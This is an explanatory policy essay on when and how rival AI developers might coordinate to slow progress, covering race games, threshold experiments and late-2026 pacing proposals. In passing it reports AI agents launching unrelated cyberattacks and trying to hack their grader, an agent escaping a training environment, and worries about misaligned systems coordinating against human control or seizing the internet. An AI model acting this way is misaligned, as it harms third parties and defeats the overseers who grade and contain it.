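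The evidence can also be too vague to show whether a trigger has been reached. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a 15-hour trigger might have been passed long before or still be more than a doubling away. METR's October assessment likewise did not settle whether Anthropic had reached its own trigger, a doubled pace of progress. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that companies would keep conditional promises to pause, because the evidence, some of it about what rivals will do, would be ambiguous, and companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

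A single trigger for every danger is also a problem because the dangers may arrive at different times. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a study of the United Kingdom, notes that restrictions which start everywhere at once can come too early in some places and too late in others. Similarly, AI might become dangerous in hacking a year before it does in biology, and a trigger based on an average of many benchmarks would then come too late for hacking and too early for biology.

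Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for models to cross capability thresholds, because he sees no way to avoid disputes about whether a model is too risky. Computing power is much easier to measure. But a fixed limit loosens as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a company can do nine times as much with the same computing power.

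All triggers assume that a warning will come in time. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan agreed that he was assuming this, and said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't looked hard enough for one. Cotra worried that very capable misaligned systems might coordinate to undermine human control, which would make it unsafe to rely on some AIs to keep others in check. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic, and says that even after a clear and frightening warning, people might respond feebly or make things worse, as many think they did with COVID-19.

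### Keeping options open

Amodei's June 2026 essay explains why Anthropic had so far asked for modest policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on how AI affects jobs. In 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell what form the risks would take, so it supported laws that would reveal more about them. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage AI could do in cybersecurity, he decided it was time for binding rules. He now wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers, and the government to have the power to block models that fail.

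An option has value only if there is time left to use it. In the same essay, Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and that another year or two of the current trend will probably produce AI equal to a country of geniuses. If so, a law that Congress began work on in June 2026 could easily pass only after the AI it is meant to control has been built. He also worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind AI's progress.

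In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose building the capacity to regulate before deciding what to regulate. Governments would hire experts, protect whistleblowers, set up secure ways to share information, learn to test models, and write legal definitions that an agency can update quickly. Expertise takes years to build, so the timing rule strongly supports starting on it early. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible. That is believable for whistleblower protection, but less so for mandatory testing before release, which they also propose. A government with experts and flexible powers may also use those powers too soon, as Ball fears.

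Some measures are worth taking however fast AI progresses. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from March 2025, suggests removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI, and building AI tools that help people make decisions and strike deals. Better security against model theft is another such measure. These measures would be useful even if progress stopped next year, so nobody has to settle the forecast first. But most are mild, and a government that took only these measures would have no way to stop a dangerous model.

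Some campaigners for an indefinite pause say that their demand is also independent of timelines, and that a strategy which changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. This argument works for people who, like these campaigners, already consider the risk too high. But the forecast matters a great deal to anyone who thinks dangerous AI may be decades away, because an indefinite pause would sacrifice more than almost any other measure.

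A short enough timeline rules out most other choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. If Christiano is right, a law that takes 24 months would come at least a year too late, and only measures that governments and companies can carry out within months are still worth starting.

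## Why does uncertain timing make agreement between rivals harder?

Rival AI developers who would like to slow down together can do so only if each thinks holding back is better than racing, which depends on how near each believes the danger to be. A government, by contrast, can decide when to start on a law based on its own estimate of how near the danger is.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies are deciding whether to race or hold back over the next year. If both race, the winner earns 90 and the loser 10, so a race is worth 50 to each on average. A company that races while the other holds back is sure to win. If both hold back, they share the market and earn 40 each, less than the average from racing because of the delay. But AI may reach a level neither company can control. If that level is less than a year away and either company races, both suffer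 an expected loss of 60.

| | Danger more than a year away | Danger within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 each | 40 each |
| Both race | 50 each | -10 each |
| One races alone | 90 for the racer, 10 for the other | 30 for the racer, -50 for the other |

Let p be the chance that the danger falls within the year. A mutual race is then worth 50 - 60p to each company, and racing alone is worth 90 - 60p. A company that puts p below about 17% prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, even if it trusts its rival completely. Between 17% and 83%, both companies prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each would do better still by racing while the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs inspections. Above 83%, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so a company will hold back as long as it expects its rival to. This is a stag hunt, in which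 the only obstacle to agreement is a lack of trust.

Now let company A put the chance at 80% and company B at 10%. By A's reckoning a mutual race is worth 2, so it badly wants to hold back together for 40. By B's reckoning the race is worth 44, so B refuses. If they compared their evidence and settled on 45%, the race would be worth 23 to each, and both would sign. (If they settled on 10%, neither would.)

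The two companies might disagree only about the doubling time, so B need not be reckless. If both think AI will become dangerous at eight times its present level, the danger is three doublings away. Three doublings take about 11 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 21 months if it is seven. METR's estimates of the doubling time have moved from one of these figures to the other in under two years.

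In principle, the disagreement could help. B should be willing to sign an agreement that restrains it only if the danger turns out to be near, because B thinks that is very unlikely. But both companies would have to agree in advance on the same warning sign, and the sign would have to appear early enough to act on.

People who write about the AI race often argue over which of these games it is. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives an example with two countries in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Beating a rival that rushes lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, but rushing when the rival holds back raises it from 10% to 50%. These odds make the race a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call it a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025),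 in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

In the game above, either label can fit the same two companies, depending on how near they think the danger is. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries have the same beliefs, which leaves out the problem of A and B. Carlsmith considers it and notes that a player who doesn't believe in the danger fits neither game, because they wouldn't want a mutual slowdown even if it were guaranteed.

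### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Agreement can also fail when everyone has the same information and is equally unsure. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported experiments in which groups could pay to avoid a simulated catastrophe. Not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups didn't know how much they had to pay to avoid it.

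Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the amount of uncertainty in an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. The students first made a non-binding announcement of what they meant to contribute, and then made one real decision. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while the others knew only a range, from which a computer picked the number afterwards.

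| Chips needed | Groups out of ten that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

The sudden collapse between the second and third rows is what the theory predicts. Imagine a group on course to buy enough chips for the top of the range, and one player who considers keeping back a single expensive chip. That saves €1 and gives up €0.05. If the range is R chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which costs the player €15/R on average. Keeping it back pays when

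0.95 > 15/R

which is true when R is above 15.8. The second row has a range of 10 and the third a range of 20. When the threshold is known exactly, one missing chip costs the player the full €15. In an earlier theoretical paper, Barrett wrote that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

The cost of success doesn't explain why the groups failed. Even with the widest range, buying all 200 chips would have left each student with €30, compared with €20 if everyone bought only the cheap chips and then suffered the loss.

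Real warnings arrive after people have already been acting under uncertainty for some time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups that knew they needed $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 didn't help (38%). Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 seemed to help (61%), but with ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be chance.

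With such a wide range, a group maximised its expected earnings by paying $107, which gave it a 44% chance of success. The real groups paid $101 on average, so the 42% does not show much failure to cooperate. Cooperation failed more clearly after the wide warning, when groups would have done best to raise their total to $156 but paid only $109.

Large AI developers are in some ways better placed to cooperate than anonymous students. There are only a few of them, they deal with each other for years, and they can sign contracts and let inspectors in. Each is also big enough for its own decision to change the risk noticeably. But a student who broke a pledge saved only a few euros, whereas a developer that breaks one might take its rivals' customers. Developers also have no agreed odds, while the students all knew the same ones. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports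 mixed evidence on whether unknown odds make cooperation harder than known ones.

We can learn little about AI from the percentages in these experiments. Cooperation collapsed once the threshold was uncertain by about 7% either way, and estimates of dangerous AI capabilities can easily differ by a factor of ten. But the dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at 158 chips. Developers can therefore keep to an agreement despite great uncertainty about where the threshold lies if they expect crossing it to ruin them, but probably not if they expect a manageable accident.

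### The timing trap

Waiting for better evidence does not by itself solve the problem, because a lead usually becomes more valuable as the danger gets closer. AI that helps build its successor could turn a small lead into a large one, and a company that falls behind still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

The game can include this. Suppose inspectors catch a company that secretly races with probability d, and its rival then starts racing too. If winning is worth W, and a mutual race is still worth 50 - 60p on average, holding back pays when

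d ≥ (W - 60p - 40)/(W - 50)

| Stage | Chance that danger is within the year | Winner and loser get | Would both sign? | Chance of catching a cheat that the agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 90 and 10 | No | – |
| Middle | 45% | 90 and 10 | Yes | 58% |
| Late | 80% | 150 and -50 | Yes | 62% |

Both companies become much more worried between the middle and late stages, but inspections have to be slightly better at the late stage because a lead has become more valuable. If its value had not risen, a 5% chance of catching a cheat would have been enough at that stage. All these numbers are invented, and if fear grew faster than the value of a lead, waiting would make agreement easier.

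Inspectors also have less time to catch a cheat the longer a pause lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other, that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the trailing country secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it can put more computing power into the secret project. The visible gap between the countries stays the same during the pause.

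When countries have less time to respond, they need more intensive monitoring, and at some point it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement's limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. A rival that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is worrying for AI companies of similar size.

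Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast for any real treaty. The shrinking response time is a more solid result because it depends only on growing computing power and a frozen target. More encouragingly, Gan also finds that at the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three.

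Exponential growth shortens the time for negotiation too. If AI doubles every 3.6 months, rivals who become convinced of the danger only when it reaches a quarter of the dangerous level have about seven months left to agree. Barrett and Dannenberg note that early warning signals for climate thresholds arrive late and can be false alarms. Carlsmith is more hopeful about political will because he thinks it could change dramatically once AI starts to transform people's lives.

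### What rivals know about each other

Sharing information may help rivals avoid the factual disagreements that can destroy an agreement, but when they have no agreement, it can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c - s wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

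For two teams that regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, their formulas give these risks:

| μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting corners, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands may already be ahead, and then cutting corners only adds risk. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which a little less safety decides who wins. But this openness is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own capability. If the teams mind losing only half as much and μ is 1, openness lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

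Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. The better-placed side no longer always wins, and its chance depends on its lead and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(-m·lead))

Greater decisiveness (a higher m) usually makes the race riskier, because cutting corners gives a larger advantage. Between two equal rivals, one that lowers its safety by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, and 65% if m is 6. In the main example, openness is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6 and more dangerous above that.

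Their historical cases show that better information can calm a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have calmed this race. In the satellite race, it had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets really were ahead in satellites, and they sped up their own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

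AI development is partly secret, because anyone can test a released model but only its developer knows what it hasn't released. Suppose two companies are equally advanced, each keeps a new model to itself for three months, and capability doubles every four months. A company that compares its own unreleased model with its rival's released one will think it is ahead by a factor of about 1.7. A careful company will allow for its rival's unreleased model, but it has to guess how capable that model is.

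This kind of mistake can prevent an agreement even when both sides agree about the danger. In the first game, the companies have 80 to share if they hold back. If both put p at 45%, a company with an 80% chance of winning expects 47 from a race, and its rival expects -1. They could still agree on an unequal split, such as 55 and 25. But if each thinks it has the 80% chance, each demands at least 47. Their demands then total at least 94, so no split of 80 will satisfy both.

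Even if the leading company truthfully warns that its newest model is dangerous, rivals may suspect that it wants everyone to stop development while it is ahead. To prove the warning, the company might have to reveal how the model works. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research pace because that evidence might help other developers. Carlsmith sees the same difficulty with international inspections, because a country that shows inspectors why its next model is safe may expect its methods to leak.

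In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that checking one would expose secrets about the other. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AI matches people at most tasks, when states are likely to misjudge one another. She suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports Kreps on openness, as long as small leads don't decide the race, but it doesn't support speeding up the race.

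### When uncertainty makes agreement easier

Uncertainty about who will win can help rivals agree. In the example with 80 to share, two companies that both think their chances are even expect 23 each from a race, while an equal split would give each of them 40, so they have nothing to haggle over. If one company knows it has an 80% chance, it will accept an equal split only if it thinks the danger is above 57%, compared with 17% for companies with even chances.

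Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar effect in a model of two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state's choice depends most on how bad it thinks losing control would be. When the states are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, the one in front expects to win and the one behind becomes desperate. With moderate uncertainty, neither is sure it can win, and both would choose to pause under a wider range of conditions. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, but anyone can check the mathematics.

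In their model, racing is also most tempting when the two states are nearly level. This seems to conflict with the example of the two evenly matched companies, but the outcome is uncertain for a different reason in each case. If research depends heavily on luck, neither company can be confident of winning, and cutting corners gains little. If the companies are level but the race is decisive, a small sacrifice of safety can win it.

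In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, so neither company could be sure of staying ahead. This uncertainty favours an agreement as long as a small lead is easy to lose. If AI comes to do much of the research needed to build its successors, a lead of a few months may start to grow by itself, and the leading company may notice this before anyone else.

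## How have AI developers tried to coordinate their pace?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that "it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". If progress accelerates a lot, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked for an international effort because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

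Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan signed the statement. Pachocki and Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, were publicly disagreeing by December about how to measure the pace. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, admitted in a comment to being surprised by the speed of progress every few months, despite updating predictions each time. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

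People who disagree about how near the danger is can all sign a request like this, because they lose almost nothing by signing if the danger turns out to be far away. An actual limit would require them to give up much more. Attempts to set one began that autumn.

### From Astra to Amodei's essay

In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). This was one company's decision about one model, prompted by a specific danger rather than the general pace of progress. The slowdown can't have delayed OpenAI for long, since the company had released both GPT-6 Astra and its successor by mid-November.

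On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the whole industry to slow down. In June he was still describing a fast but steady trend, but he now wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Outsiders could not check this at the time because METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up only in November.

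Amodei's second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

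Amodei's warning implies an estimate of how close AI already was to that level. If capability, measured by time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months, the swarm he feared in 6 to 12 months would be about three to ten times as capable as those of September. If it doubles every seven months, the swarm would be only 1.8 to 3.3 times as capable.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and whether it keeps its promises. Banking supervisors already work inside some banks in this way.
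2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, which needed no new law.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. His support was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, although Anthropic is also a major customer of his data centres. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and none of the three had agreed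 to a definition of "slow".

Critics responded just as quickly. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. The criticism has some merit, because a limit that holds everyone near the present frontier favors the companies already there, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the endorsements came from the competitors that would gain most from overtaking Anthropic.

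David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would only let America's adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they waited for the government, he wrote, people would know that the talk of slowing down was either an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

### The White House accord

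On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump. Altman later described the voluntary commitments as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices, and Amodei said the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. These deadlines do not limit how fast a company may advance.

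The evaluators arrived faster. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently but may have to remove confidential information or accept delays. These evaluators make it possible to check whether a company that has promised to slow down is doing so, though they don't slow anything down themselves.

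### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a response that quotes it at length, Lifland supports much of the proposal but considers it far too weak.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is to pace the frontier as a whole. The government's power to block dangerous models, which he had called for in June, would extend to models that a company trains only for its own use. Otherwise, a developer could obey every rule on releases while using a much stronger model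 in private.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights two of Amodei's conditions that bear on Palihapitiya's charge. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply with the law. A company that only wanted comfortable rules probably wouldn't ask for either, though strict rules can also be harder on small rivals than on a large company.

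The most specific proposal is Amodei's speed limit, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable model may not help to improve future models. An agency could make the period much longer. Amodei doesn't want to stop AI companies from using AI for routine work such as filtering data, as they have long done. But he thinks no company should let AI build its own successor without any human involvement, which might soon happen. The waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere between the two.

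Anthropic will start with 14 days as an experiment. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), it has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

### How much time does a wait buy?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does a quick calculation. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. If nothing at all happens during the 14-day wait for each generation, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days.

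Even that is too generous, as Häggström suspects, because research doesn't stop during the wait. The developer carries on with its previous model. Suppose a new model makes research r times as fast as the previous one did. In a wait of w days, the developer then gets through work that would have taken w/r days with the new model, so the time lost is

delay per model = w·(1 - 1/r)

If r is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days. The next table uses invented numbers to show six successive models. The first takes 120 days to build, each one needs the same amount of work, and each makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. At any moment, the developer uses the newest model whose wait is over. The starting model has just finished training on day 0.

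| Model | Finished with no wait | Delay with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | day 120 | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Second | day 200 | 9 | 40 | 60 |
| Third | day 253 | 14 | 60 | 87 |
| Fourth | day 289 | 19 | 78 | 108 |
| Fifth | day 313 | 23 | 92 | 131 |
| Sixth | day 328 | 28 | 107 | 150 |

The 14-day wait delays the sixth model by four weeks, a third of Häggström's figure. If each model doubled the speed of research instead, the formula would give a delay of six weeks, provided each model still took more than 14 days to build.

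More detailed models give similar results. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence from a 14-day wait at 37 days. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. He expects Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining to gain only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues.

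Häggström is right that 14 days is very little. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he complained that Amodei wanted to slow down only to 50, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei, who rejects any full stop, calls the 14 days a "first small step". Lifland sees some value in practising the technique.

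Amodei's target is an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period of 60 to 90 days wouldn't add that much. An agency could lengthen the period, and his other principles might add more time.

A wait does have one effect that the table doesn't show. Without one, the building times in this example shrink so fast that infinitely many models would fit into 360 days. Any wait, however short, prevents this, because for the next 14 days the developer can use only models that already exist. Amodei compares the rule to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, and in this respect the comparison is fair. Development would still be very fast with a 14-day wait, since the sixth model would take 20 days to build instead of 16.

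### Who decides what counts as faster?

It is easy to count the days a developer has waited, but someone has to judge which models the rules cover. Anthropic's wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's proposed law only to one with "significantly greater" capabilities. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer that trains seven models a year improves by two points each time, which is barely distinguishable from noise. The developer could then argue that no single model was a significant advance.

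Other speed limits have the same problem. For example, a law against doubling the old pace would be hard to enforce if estimates were as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic. Developers who want to agree on a limit therefore have to agree on a measure first, and OpenAI suggested one on 22 November.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a word or a piece of a word, the model gives every possible token a probability. Suppose the next three tokens of a text are ones to which it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. For n tokens, the formula is

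perplexity = (p₁·p₂· … ·pₙ)^(-1/n)

In this case the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here and is better when lower.

OpenAI's losses, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), convert as follows if they are natural logarithms.

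| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

These small differences compound. Over a 100-token passage, the mathematical model gives the true text a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does.

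Perplexity is a useful indicator of AI progress because it can still measure improvement after models have answered a benchmark's hardest questions. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power doesn't account for. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra calling it a natural metric for many ways of pacing AI development.

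OpenAI's figures also changed people's views of how fast AI is progressing. They show a steep acceleration in 2026, and Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI took its measurements, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

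Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on Pachocki's idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

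They argue for shared rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. They say, for example, that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. That goes too far, since a rule that a company must prove its safeguards first could be strict, although nobody can tell whether it would be until someone specifies a number.

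Naming a threshold in advance is difficult because a model's loss doesn't show what it can do. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI knows that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 only because it has already built a model that can do it. It can't know in advance whether the first model capable of escaping human control will come at 0.72 or 0.60.

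### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the losses of Anthropic's own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

A perplexity limit leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, above all reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. By Epoch AI's rule of five points per doubling of the time horizon, that gap is more than four doublings, which a perplexity limit would not have detected. OpenAI's pretraining also barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit fixed at GPT-4's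 perplexity in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period, when its best models' time horizon rose from a few minutes to hours.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure this gap using models that anyone can download. He estimates that models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies, a strict perplexity limit would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about seven, roughly the pace that METR first reported in 2025. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, particularly once companies had nothing else left to improve.

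Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning if pretraining is limited, and thinks this may be more dangerous. A model can learn to earn its rewards by cheating, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack their grader.

Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose its loss is 0.70 on ordinary tokens, but one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. Its average loss is then 0.83, which makes it look weaker than the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs.

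These objections apply mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores later training, is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to particular dangers and has an unknown floor. The unknown floor poses the same problem as an unknown ceiling. No model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows how much of the remaining error models could still remove. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of pacing, and could be part of a good system.

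### What has actually happened

Several of these measures have taken effect, but most are still promises or proposals.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra and pauses its top models | Done in August and September, by OpenAI's account |
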